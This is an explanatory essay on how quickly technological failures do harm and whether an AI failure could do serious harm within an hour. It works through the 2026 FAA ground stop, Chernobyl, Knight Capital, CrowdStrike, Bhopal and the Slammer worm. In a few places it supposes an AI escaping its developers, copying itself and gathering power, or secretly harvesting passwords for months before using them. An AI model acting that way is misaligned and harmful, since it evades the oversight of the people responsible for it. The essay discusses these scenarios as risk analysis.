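# How fast technological failures do harm, and whether an AI failure could do serious harm within an hour

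## What it means for harm to happen within an hour

Technological failures vary widely in how long they take to do damage. An aircraft collision is over in seconds, a computer fault can halt a national service in an afternoon, and a harmful building material can take decades to make people ill. The faster the damage happens, the less anyone can do to limit it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made speed a more pressing concern, because AI software works faster than people do and many organisations run copies of the same system. Some of these systems are AI agents, which use software tools to carry out many steps without a person approving each one. An agent that goes wrong could do a great deal before anybody checks on it. Whether it could do serious harm in under an hour depends on what counts as serious and when the hour begins, and people may disagree about the answer only because they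 start the hour at different points.

A recent failure in which AI seems to have played no part shows how much turns on where the hour begins.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On that Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, told every airport in the country to hold its departing flights, an order known as a ground stop. ABC News's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the first unstable radar and communications data at 3:36 p.m. Eastern, the order at 3:54 and the return of departures at 8:15. Other accounts differ by some minutes. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA puts the start at about 3:30, and the instability reached 17 of the 22 en route centres, which manage aircraft flying between regions.

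About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order went out. Controllers and pilots used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to bring those flights down safely, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. More than 18,000 flights were cancelled over three days, and more than 1.5 million passengers were disrupted, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

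Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave the latest official explanation to a House subcommittee on 1 December, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his testimony. L3Harris Technologies, the contractor that operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing copper lines with optical fibre. On 21 October one of its technicians tried to install a new device at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, failed, and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre line he was connecting had a fault. The fault kept the device from configuring itself properly, and he forced the change through. More than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds then spread over a backup copper line and across the network, and overloaded older routers, the machines that direct network traffic. L3Harris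 eventually blocked El Dorado and a second suspect site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network settled.

The companies involved dispute parts of this account. Bedford blames a bad installation and an improper configuration, based on a preliminary analysis. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new device, replies that it operated as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary broadcasting feature switched on. None of the three explanations involves AI. On the evening of the stop, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, ruled out the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, saying it only makes recommendations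 to controllers and is not connected to the agency's main control systems. Ryan (2026) reported both statements in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* while the inquiry was still open, but nothing in the later testimony contradicts them.

### The clocks in a failure

Several different intervals were running that day, and each has its own name.

| Term | Meaning | On 13 November |
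|---|---|---|
| Latent period | The time during which a fault or hidden process exists before it starts to do damage | At least 23 days, counting from the failed installation |
| Onset time | The time from the event that sets off a failure to the first serious harm | 18 to 24 minutes from unstable data to the halt of departures, plus however long the flood took to build |
| Doubling time | The time in which the number of affected machines, people or accounts doubles | Too short to read off the published times |
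| Detection delay | The time from the first harmful act to the moment someone able to respond recognises it | Under half an hour for the danger, hours for its source |
| Containment time | The time from detection to the end of further damage | 4 hours 21 minutes from the order to the return of departures; cancellations went on for days |
| Point of no return | The moment after which no available response can undo or limit the harm in question | Never came for the aircraft in the air |

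Eighteen minutes, nearly five hours and three weeks are all defensible figures for how long the failure took. News reports mostly gave the length of the stop, which is close to the containment time. The onset time and the detection delay matter more for judging whether a disaster could strike before people can react.

Even the onset time involves a choice. The FAA itself caused the harm that travellers felt at 3:54. According to The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026), the agency stopped departures because it could not identify a root cause, accepting definite disruption to avoid a possible collision. If it had waited, the disruption would have started later, but the danger to life would have grown. Much the same will hold for any failure that people end by switching something off, because the shutdown itself causes part of the damage.

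Detection also has two parts, noticing the failure and finding its cause. The FAA needed only to notice that its data had become unreliable, because its prepared response didn't require a diagnosis. To end the flood, someone first had to find where it came from. That took hours, and an FAA employee helped, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. A review by Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, concluded that the episode lasted longer because L3Harris was slow to detect the instability. Cisco has an interest in that conclusion, but Duffy said much the same. The usual remedy, shifting work to a neighbouring centre, was impossible because the flood had hit both the primary and the backup systems, as the safety expert Jeff Guzzetti explained in WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground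 stop might have been shorter*.

A program that acts a thousand times faster than a person also does not necessarily cause harm a thousand times faster. At the reported rate, the new equipment made between 216,000 and 270,000 connection attempts in the eighteen minutes before the order. Each took a few thousandths of a second, and no single attempt hurt anyone. Harm came only as fast as the network filled up and controllers lost confidence in their screens.

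The latent period needs the most scrutiny in any account of sudden catastrophe. On 13 November the last stage was quick, but the first sign of trouble, the abandoned installation, had appeared three weeks earlier, and nobody treated it as a warning. "It happened within an hour" can therefore mean only that the final stage was short or, much more strongly, that there was nothing to notice before the final stage began. The ground stop fits the weaker meaning and probably not the stronger one. The same would be true of an AI system that spent months quietly collecting passwords and then used them all in ten minutes. The months would be the latent period, and the ten minutes would be the onset time.

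One hour is a round number, but it falls near a real limit on what institutions can do. During the FAA ground stop, it was long enough for officials to carry out a rehearsed response but not to diagnose the problem. According to CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop*, within an hour of the first instability the FAA had stopped departures, the transportation secretary had put out a statement and the White House had several agencies on a call. Officials did not identify the problem until the fourth hour.

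Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are longer still. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the rules for AI developers. California allows 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A failure that lasted an hour could be over long before a report was due, so whoever was operating the system at the time would have to stop it.

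### Four sizes of harm

The other half of the ambiguity lies in the word "serious". Four levels of severity keep the cases apart.

1. Loss to one organisation. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, after faulty software went live.
2. Disruption or loss on a national scale. The ground stop belongs to this level.
3. Mass death. An airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025 and killed 67 people, the toll given in The Independent's *FAA head vows to maintain safety measures*. This is close to the bottom of the level, which runs from dozens of deaths up to many millions.
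4. Extinction or permanent loss of human control. There is no past case. One imagined route is an AI system that escapes its developers, gathers resources, copies itself and builds up power until nobody can take that power back.

Published definitions of "catastrophe" do not match these levels exactly. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They consider this consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models. "Casualties" ordinarily includes the injured as well as the dead. The threshold is lower than what many people mean by "catastrophe", and it spans the upper part of the second level and the bottom of the third.

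The Washington collision meets the threshold for deaths, but the same paper's definition also requires a catastrophe to persistently affect many people over a wide area, which a single crash does not do. The ground stop covered a whole country but led to no reported deaths, so it could qualify only on cost. A loss of $1 billion spread over 1.5 million passengers would be about $670 each, including the airlines' losses. That figure is not absurd, and a longer stop might well have cost billions.

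Much of the answer therefore depends on where the threshold for "catastrophe" is set. If dozens of casualties are enough, anything able to crash an aircraft or a train can cause one in seconds, and few would dispute that an AI system controlling such a machine could do so within an hour. If the threshold is financial, the failure may take minutes but the losses may take days to reach it. Airlines cancelled about 9,200 flights on the Friday of the ground stop and more than 6,150 on the Saturday, when the network was already working again, according to NDTV Profit (2026). For millions to die, something physical has to reach millions of people, and weapons, diseases and food shortages spread at different speeds. Extinction would have to reach everyone, including people in remote places. The higher the threshold, the harder it is for the whole event to happen within an hour, and the less past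 experience there is to judge by.

For the highest level, the point of no return may matter more than the harm itself. People could lose the ability to regain control of a system in one afternoon and suffer the consequences only years later. Whether that disaster counts as fast or slow depends on whether it is timed to the last chance of preventing it or to the first death.

### Speed of harm, arrival date and takeoff

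The speed of harm is the time between a harmful act and its damage. It is easy to confuse with two other ideas in arguments about AI risk, the arrival date and takeoff. The arrival date is the year in which AI reaches some level of ability, such as matching people at most kinds of work. Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people dispute whether that would take days or decades.

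When powerful AI arrives, how quickly its abilities then grow, and how quickly a failure does harm are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. Even if very powerful AI is fifty years away and its abilities then grow slowly, an ordinary agent with today's abilities and too much access could delete a hospital's records in a minute. Takeoff could also begin next year and last a week, and the resulting system might still need years to do its greatest harm if that meant building factories or winning people's trust. The device in Arkansas had no intelligence, yet departures across a continent stopped within half an hour of the first reported trouble. A forecast that powerful AI will come soon is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an AI disaster would be quick.

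A fast takeoff would leave people less time to build monitoring and practise responses, which would lengthen the detection delay and the containment time when something went wrong. It could also produce systems better at hiding a latent process. These are reasons to expect that a harm of a given speed would be harder to stop, but the harm itself could still be fast or slow.

The question at each of the four levels of severity is whether serious harm, or the point of no return, can come less than an hour after the first harmful act. The first harmful act is the step that begins the damage or directly sets it going, such as an agent's command to delete a database or a person's release of a toxin. Earlier preparation counts as latent period. If an AI system helps someone design a weapon that he uses a year later, the hour starts when he uses it, though the best chance to prevent the harm may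 have come during that year. The ground stop, which did not involve AI, partly answers the question at the second level. Its measured onset was well under an hour, but the 3,500 aircraft in the air never reached the point of no return.

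## How quickly past technologies have failed

The ground stop became a national disruption in under half an hour, and several earlier failures were faster. Investigators have timed some of them to the second, so the speeds of very different accidents can be compared.

The eleven cases below span timescales from seconds to decades, and official investigations examined most of them in detail. The cases are hand-picked, so they show how fast technologies have failed but cannot be used to estimate how often they fail. They also lean towards severe failures, because faults caught in time seldom lead to a public inquiry. Where the start of a failure is debatable, the table gives more than one figure. For the blackouts, containment time runs until power was restored.

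| Case | Latent period | Onset time | Detection delay | Containment time | Deaths or losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, April 1986 | Over 2 years (flawed control rods) | 45 seconds from the start of the test, 9 from the shutdown command | Seconds in the control room, far longer outside it | About 10 days of heavy release | About 30 deaths within months; estimates of later cancer deaths begin in the thousands |
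| North American blackout, August 2003 | Nearly 2 hours (failed alarm software) | About an hour from the first key line failure; 7 minutes for the cascade | Over an hour | Up to 2 days in the US, longer in Ontario | 50 million people without power |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Undated gaps in voltage control | 26 seconds from the first large loss of generation | Too late to prevent the collapse | About 12 hours in Portugal, 15½ in Spain | All mainland load in both countries; a few deaths |
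| Flash Crash, May 2010 | No single hidden fault | 9 to 13 minutes | About 13 minutes, by an automatic rule | About 15 minutes | Nearly 1,000 points off the Dow, mostly regained |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 7 years (untested code), days (missed server) | Minutes at most | Minutes | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 142 days | Seconds to minutes on each machine | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, 10 days to recover | About 8.5 million computers; billions of dollars |
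| Bhopal gas release, December 1984 | About 6 months (safety equipment out of use) | Roughly 3 hours from water entering the tank, under an hour from the main release | An hour or more | About 2 hours of release | At least 3,800 deaths, probably many more |
| Silicon Valley Bank run, March 2023 | About a year | 1 day | Hours | About 3 days | About $20 billion, on the first official estimate |
| Asbestos | 20 to 50 years in each person | No single trigger | Decades | Still running | Over 200,000 deaths a year |
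| Leaded petrol | Years | No single trigger | About 50 years for low doses | About 50 years more | Damage to children's brains and adults' hearts worldwide |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | About 50 years | No single trigger | Under 10 years | Until the 2060s over Antarctica | Thinner ozone layer, more skin cancer |

The Knight failure was at the first level of severity, loss to one organisation. The blackouts, the Flash Crash, CrowdStrike and the bank run caused national disruption or losses, and the CrowdStrike disruption crossed borders. Chernobyl, Bhopal and asbestos caused mass death. No case came close to extinction or permanent loss of human control.

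### Chernobyl

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was wrecked less than a minute after its operators began a test. The fullest official chronology is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their first account of the disaster. The operators wanted to know whether a turbine coasting to a stop after its steam was cut off could power the reactor's cooling pumps. They meant to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but during the preparations the power fell to 30 megawatts, and they got it back only to 200. By then they had pulled almost all the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons, out as far as they would go.

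In that state a small disturbance could grow. The cooling water also absorbed neutrons, so when some of it boiled into steam, the reaction sped up and boiled more water. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation, but not at low power with the rods out. A computer could calculate how much the rods could still slow the reaction, but each reading took 10 to 15 minutes and the computer was about 50 metres from the control desk. Specialists who ran the calculation after the accident found a reserve equal to eight rods, below the permitted minimum of 15.

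At 1:23:04 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl shut off the steam to the turbine, and four of the reactor's eight cooling-water pumps began to slow. Less water flowed through the core, and more of it boiled. At 1:23:40 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods down into the core. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully, and most of them had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. As they descended, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which sped up the reaction there before the absorber could slow it. Power alarms went off three seconds after the button was pressed. Six seconds later, at 1:23:49, a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The space around the core could withstand about two such bursts at once. Any more would lift the core's 2,000-tonne cover and tear the remaining channels.

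These times are less exact than they look, because the recording program had a low priority on the plant's computer and had stopped three times in the last hour. The IAEA's advisers are also not certain what started the surge. They think the rods were probably decisive, but that a failing pump or a burst pipe could also have caused a surge in a reactor in that condition.

Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found this effect of the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. Apparently most people who heard of the effect thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

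The response outside the control room was much slower. According to *Chernobyl Timeline* (Greenspan, 2019), Soviet authorities first denied the accident and then acted slowly to contain it. They began evacuating Pripyat, the nearest town, about 36 hours after the explosion, and the reactor kept releasing large amounts of radioactive material for about ten days. Two workers died on the first night or soon after. Another 28 people, mostly firefighters and plant staff, died of radiation sickness over the following months. Many of them had received a fatal dose within the first few hours, weeks before they died.

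### Two blackouts

Power grids can fail nearly as fast over a much larger area. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost electricity, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), and some American customers had no power for two days. The cascade of failures lasted about seven minutes, starting just before 4:06 p.m.

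The trouble had started well before that. The alarm software in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working at 2:14, and its operators didn't realise. From 3:05 onwards, high-voltage lines in the area failed one after another, several because they had sagged into trees. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists the causes in the final report as operator error, line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power, the part of the electricity supply that keeps voltage up. The investigators thought that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before the cascade might have kept the power on for everyone else. So although the cascade took about seven minutes, people had longer than that to act.

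Grid operators in Spain and Portugal had much less time on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators of its expert panel's final report, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected as the voltage rose and so drove it higher. Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16, and 928 a second later. At 12:33:23 the last links carrying power to France tripped and the whole Iberian system collapsed, as Enlit reported from the panel's earlier factual report.

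The cascade took 26 seconds from the first large loss to the end. Digital Substation puts it at about 90 seconds, which would place its start somewhat earlier. Either way, operators would have had trouble reading the alarms, let alone agreeing on a response. ENTSO-E describes the event as the first of its kind in Europe, so operators had little relevant experience.

Operators began restoring power 11 minutes after the collapse, using hydroelectric plants that can run without outside power, and finished at 00:22 in Portugal and 4:00 in Spain, according to the energy association AEA. Containment in Spain still took more than 2,000 times as long as the 26-second onset.

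### Knight Capital and the Flash Crash

Long before AI agents existed, trading firms were letting software act on its own, faster than anyone could follow. Of these cases, Knight Capital is the closest to an agent going wrong while its owners watch. In 2012 the firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, the SEC, describes what happened step by step.

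Knight had code called Power Peg on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. It stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested the old code. In late July 2012 Knight began installing replacement code, in stages, for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed the eighth server, which still had Power Peg.

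When the market opened at 9:30, orders with that switch set reached the eighth server and activated the old code. Without its counter, the code kept sending orders that the market had already filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff saw almost immediately that large positions were building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions,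 over 3,000 times the account's limit. It lost more than $460 million on them.

So detection took minutes at most, but it did little good because nobody had set rules for when to disconnect the system. Knight had also missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal program sent staff 97 e-mails that reported an error and included the words "Power Peg disabled". The first arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, about twice as long as the failure lasted. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them.

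Knight bore most of the damage, although its orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 disrupted the market more widely. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the US futures regulators, describes a market that was already nervous and had fewer and fewer buyers. An investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion in total, which were bets on the level of the share market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

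High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, though few new buyers had arrived. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. The Dow Jones index of leading shares dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading at 2:45 p.m., about 13 minutes after the selling began.

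The cause is still partly in dispute. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over deceptive orders that they said had added to the pressure on prices, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. The selling program ran as instructed, with no hidden defect like the one on Knight's servers, but its instructions were wrong for the market that afternoon.

### The CrowdStrike update

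CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows to catch malicious software early. CrowdStrike frequently sends it files of new detection rules. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed computers around the world. The file was for a part of Falcon that matches rules and is separate from its AI models.

On 28 February 2024 the company released a version of Falcon in which one part of the software defined a certain type of rule as examining 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. Testing did not expose the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read the missing item. The first four rules of this type, sent to customers in March and April, also worked.

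On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position of a list. CrowdStrike's automatic checker was designed for a list of 21 items, so it approved the rule. On customers' machines the list was shorter, and the program read past its end into memory it should not have accessed, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike did not release files of this kind in stages, so it could not catch the crash on a small group of computers first.

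CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file disabled more than 8.5 million Windows systems (The Stack's figure), an average of about 109,000 a minute. Microsoft put this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. This small share caused so much disruption because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals.

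Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. It did little for those that had, since many crashed each time they started and a technician had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97 per cent of installations of the affected type were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery was more or less complete after ten days. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the losses built up after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file.

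### Bhopal and Silicon Valley Bank

Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Union Carbide, the American parent of the plant's owner, has always maintained that an employee did it deliberately, while others blame careless washing of pipes. The water set off a reaction that heated the tank. Workers smelled a leak at around 11:30 p.m., and roughly an hour later the pressure rose sharply and gas poured out over the city while residents slept.

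The release lasted about two hours. Official death counts start at around 3,800, and estimates that include later years reach 15,000 or more. The plant had equipment meant to prevent this, but managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration about six months earlier, the flare for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber could not neutralise enough of it.

Lethal gas reached people about three hours after water entered the tank. In between, workers knew for a time that there was a leak but did not grasp how bad it was. Harm to people nearby began within minutes of the main release. This is the only failure in the table that killed thousands in a single night, and no computer played an important part in it.

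Silicon Valley Bank failed more slowly than any of the cases so far, but it still collapsed in less than two days. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose through 2022. On the afternoon of 8 March 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of them and planned to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. By the following morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers had asked to withdraw around $100 billion more. On 12 March the government promised to protect every depositor.

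Bank runs are older than mobile banking, but faster technology has shortened them from days to hours. Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days in September 2008 and became the largest bank failure in American history. On the worst day of Silicon Valley Bank's run, customers withdrew money about 25 times as fast. This was partly because they could move millions from a phone and mostly knew one another. It was also because nearly all of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, which would have given depositors good reason to hurry in any decade.

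### Harm that took decades

Some of the most damaging technologies had no single moment of failure. Cancers caused by asbestos usually develop 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in the fibres. Doctors had connected asbestos with fatal lung disease by the early twentieth century, and Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931, but it did not ban the last types until 1999. Two decades later, more than 2,000 people a year in Britain were still dying of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos at work, which is many times higher than even the high estimates of the death toll at Bhopal.

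Petrol with added lead went on sale in the United States in 1923. Within two years the additive had killed several of the workers who made it, so the industry knew it was dangerous. But it took about half a century for people to agree that the small amounts of lead in exhaust were damaging children's brains. Countries then phased out leaded petrol one by one, ending with Algeria, which stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

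The chemicals that thinned the ozone layer fit the pattern less well. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and later in spray cans, around 1930. In 1974, before anyone had measured much damage, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these chemicals would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production two years later, a quicker response than for asbestos or lead. But the chemicals last so long in the air that Antarctic ozone will probably not return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

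A harm can therefore develop slowly and still be impossible to repair quickly. Someone who worked with asbestos in 1960 may have been irreversibly harmed decades before having any symptoms. If an AI system did this kind of damage, for instance through many small errors in decisions about people's health, asking whether it could do serious harm within an hour would overlook most of the problem.

### How much warning there was

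Nearly all the quick failures followed a fault that had existed for much longer. There was therefore time to find the fault, but that is little evidence that anyone had reason to look. Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, and in any complicated system they will nearly always find something that was wrong beforehand. Most such faults never cause any harm. Other reactors of the Chernobyl type ran for years with the same rods, and many firms have old code on their servers.

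Chernobyl, Knight and CrowdStrike differed greatly in how much warning came before the failure. At Chernobyl, people with authority over the design had been told about the specific defect. Knight's staff received messages identifying the program at fault, but only on the morning of the failure and in a form they had learned to ignore. CrowdStrike's mismatch had no visible effect for 142 days, and each rule that worked made the next one look safer. A better test would have caught the mismatch, but monitoring the system would not have. Of the cases here, it is the closest to a failure with no warning signs before the final stage.

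The first response also made some failures worse, as when the Chernobyl operators pressed the shutdown button and when Knight's technicians removed the good code. Both steps seemed sensible, but the people who took them had misjudged the condition of the system. Detecting the problem sooner would not have helped them much.

### Why the quickest digital failures killed few people

Speed mattered in the Knight, CrowdStrike, Bhopal and Chernobyl failures, but the number of deaths depended on what each failure could release. Knight's servers and CrowdStrike's rule file did their damage as fast as almost anything in the table, and neither is known to have killed anyone directly. They controlled share orders and whether office computers ran, and people can cancel trades, restart machines and pay compensation. Bhopal had 40 tonnes of poison close to a crowded city, and Chernobyl's reactor held enough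 energy and radioactive material to blow itself apart and contaminate the country around it.

Software can kill quickly when it controls dangerous machinery. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control program, acting on readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The first crashed less than 15 minutes after takeoff and the second after about six minutes, killing 346 people in total. The program could not learn or plan, but it controlled a part of the tail that could overpower the pilots, which made it much more dangerous than a program trading on a stock exchange.

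Losing a service can also cause deaths, so the table's distinction between the two is less firm than it looks. Epidemiologists later estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, mostly among people whose death certificates would not have mentioned the loss of electricity. Hospitals postponed operations and appointments during the CrowdStrike outage. Any resulting deaths would show up only in similar statistical estimates, if at all.

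## What makes a failure spread in minutes or stay slow

In past failures, what the technology could release largely determined how many people died, but the connections between the system's parts had more influence on how fast the failure spread. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of those connections in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

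### Perrow's theory of accidents

Perrow sorted technologies by two properties, tight coupling and interactive complexity. A system is tightly coupled if a disturbance passes from part to part with little time to intervene. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow's description of this as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another outside the normal operating sequence, often in ways nobody planned. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, since anyone can predict where the water will go if the wall breaks. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops teaching in another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may not understand what is going wrong and have little time to find out.

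Perrow argued that in a system like that, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are common. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the others. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the safety test at Chernobyl as an example.

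Coupling affects speed more directly than complexity, which mostly delays detection. The FAA can usually get help from a neighbouring centre, but it lost that slack when the flood of connection attempts reached its primary and backup systems at the same time.

The main objection to the theory is that neither property has a unit of measurement. Perrow placed technologies on his chart by his own judgement and admitted that he had no reliable way to measure them. He put power grids on the simpler side, for instance, yet the experts who studied the Iberian blackout blamed many interacting factors. After any accident, investigators can find an interaction that nobody expected and a moment when people had too little time, so almost any accident can be made to fit the theory. Decades of safe operation don't count against it either, because an accident may still happen.

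Another group of researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had far fewer serious accidents than his theory seemed to imply. They attributed this to constant training, spare staff and equipment, prompt reporting of mistakes, and letting the people closest to a problem deal with it, whatever their rank. Perrow replied that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. He may be right, but his reply illustrates the measurement problem, because both sides can cite the same safety record as evidence.

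The Berkeley findings apply best to failures that leave people time to act, as the ground stop did. Even the best-trained crew could have done very little in the 26 seconds of the Iberian collapse.

### Copying, overload and shared faults

Perrow's two properties help explain why some systems fail quickly, but not whether a failure takes seconds or hours, which depends on how it spreads from one unit to the next. Most fast failures involve self-replication, cascading overload, or a common-mode failure.

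In self-copying spread, each affected unit goes on to affect others. Infectious diseases spread this way, as do computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines without human help. The total grows faster as more units are affected, so the doubling time largely determines how long people have to respond.

In an overload cascade, one unit fails and the others have to carry its load. Suppose ten power lines share a load equally, and each is at 80 per cent of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine rise to 89 per cent. A second failure puts the remaining eight at exactly 100 per cent, and a third puts the last seven at 114 per cent, so they all fail. If the lines had started at 95 per cent, a single failure would have brought down all ten. The speed of the cascade depends on how long an overloaded unit lasts. An overheated line may take many minutes to sag into a tree,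 but automatic protection can disconnect a line in a fraction of a second.

In a common-mode failure, many units fail at once because they share a component, an update or a flaw, as with the CrowdStrike file. The failure doesn't spread from one unit to another, so it has no doubling time. Ten million machines can fail almost as quickly as ten if the supplier can reach them all. There is also no small early outbreak to warn people, unless the supplier tries the update on a few machines first.

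Failures often combine these mechanisms. For example, the Slammer worm of January 2003 copied itself through a flaw that tens of thousands of machines shared and did most of its damage by overloading networks.

### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that a researcher had found the previous July and for which Microsoft had already released a patch. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak mainly from traffic arriving at unused internet addresses. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the real number was higher.

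The whole Slammer worm fitted into a single message of 404 bytes. Infected machines sent it to random addresses without waiting for replies, at an average of about 4,000 messages a second early on. Roughly one in 57,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to a vulnerable machine. At that rate, an infected machine would reach a new vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds, and the number of infections would double about every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a preliminary analysis, gives a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one. Infections by Code Red, a worm that reached more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes.

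The usual model of this kind of spread is the logistic equation:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected machines, N is the total number of machines that can catch the worm, and b is the rate at which one infected machine infects others at the start. The left-hand side is the number of new infections per unit of time. Early on, almost every vulnerable machine is uninfected, so the part in brackets is close to 1 and the infection grows exponentially. Later, most of the vulnerable machines the worm reaches are already infected, so the part in brackets shrinks towards 0 and growth stops.

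With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, b is ln 2 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.082 per second. Starting from one infected machine, the time to infect a fraction f of the total is:

t = (1/b) × ln[(N − 1) × f/(1 − f)]

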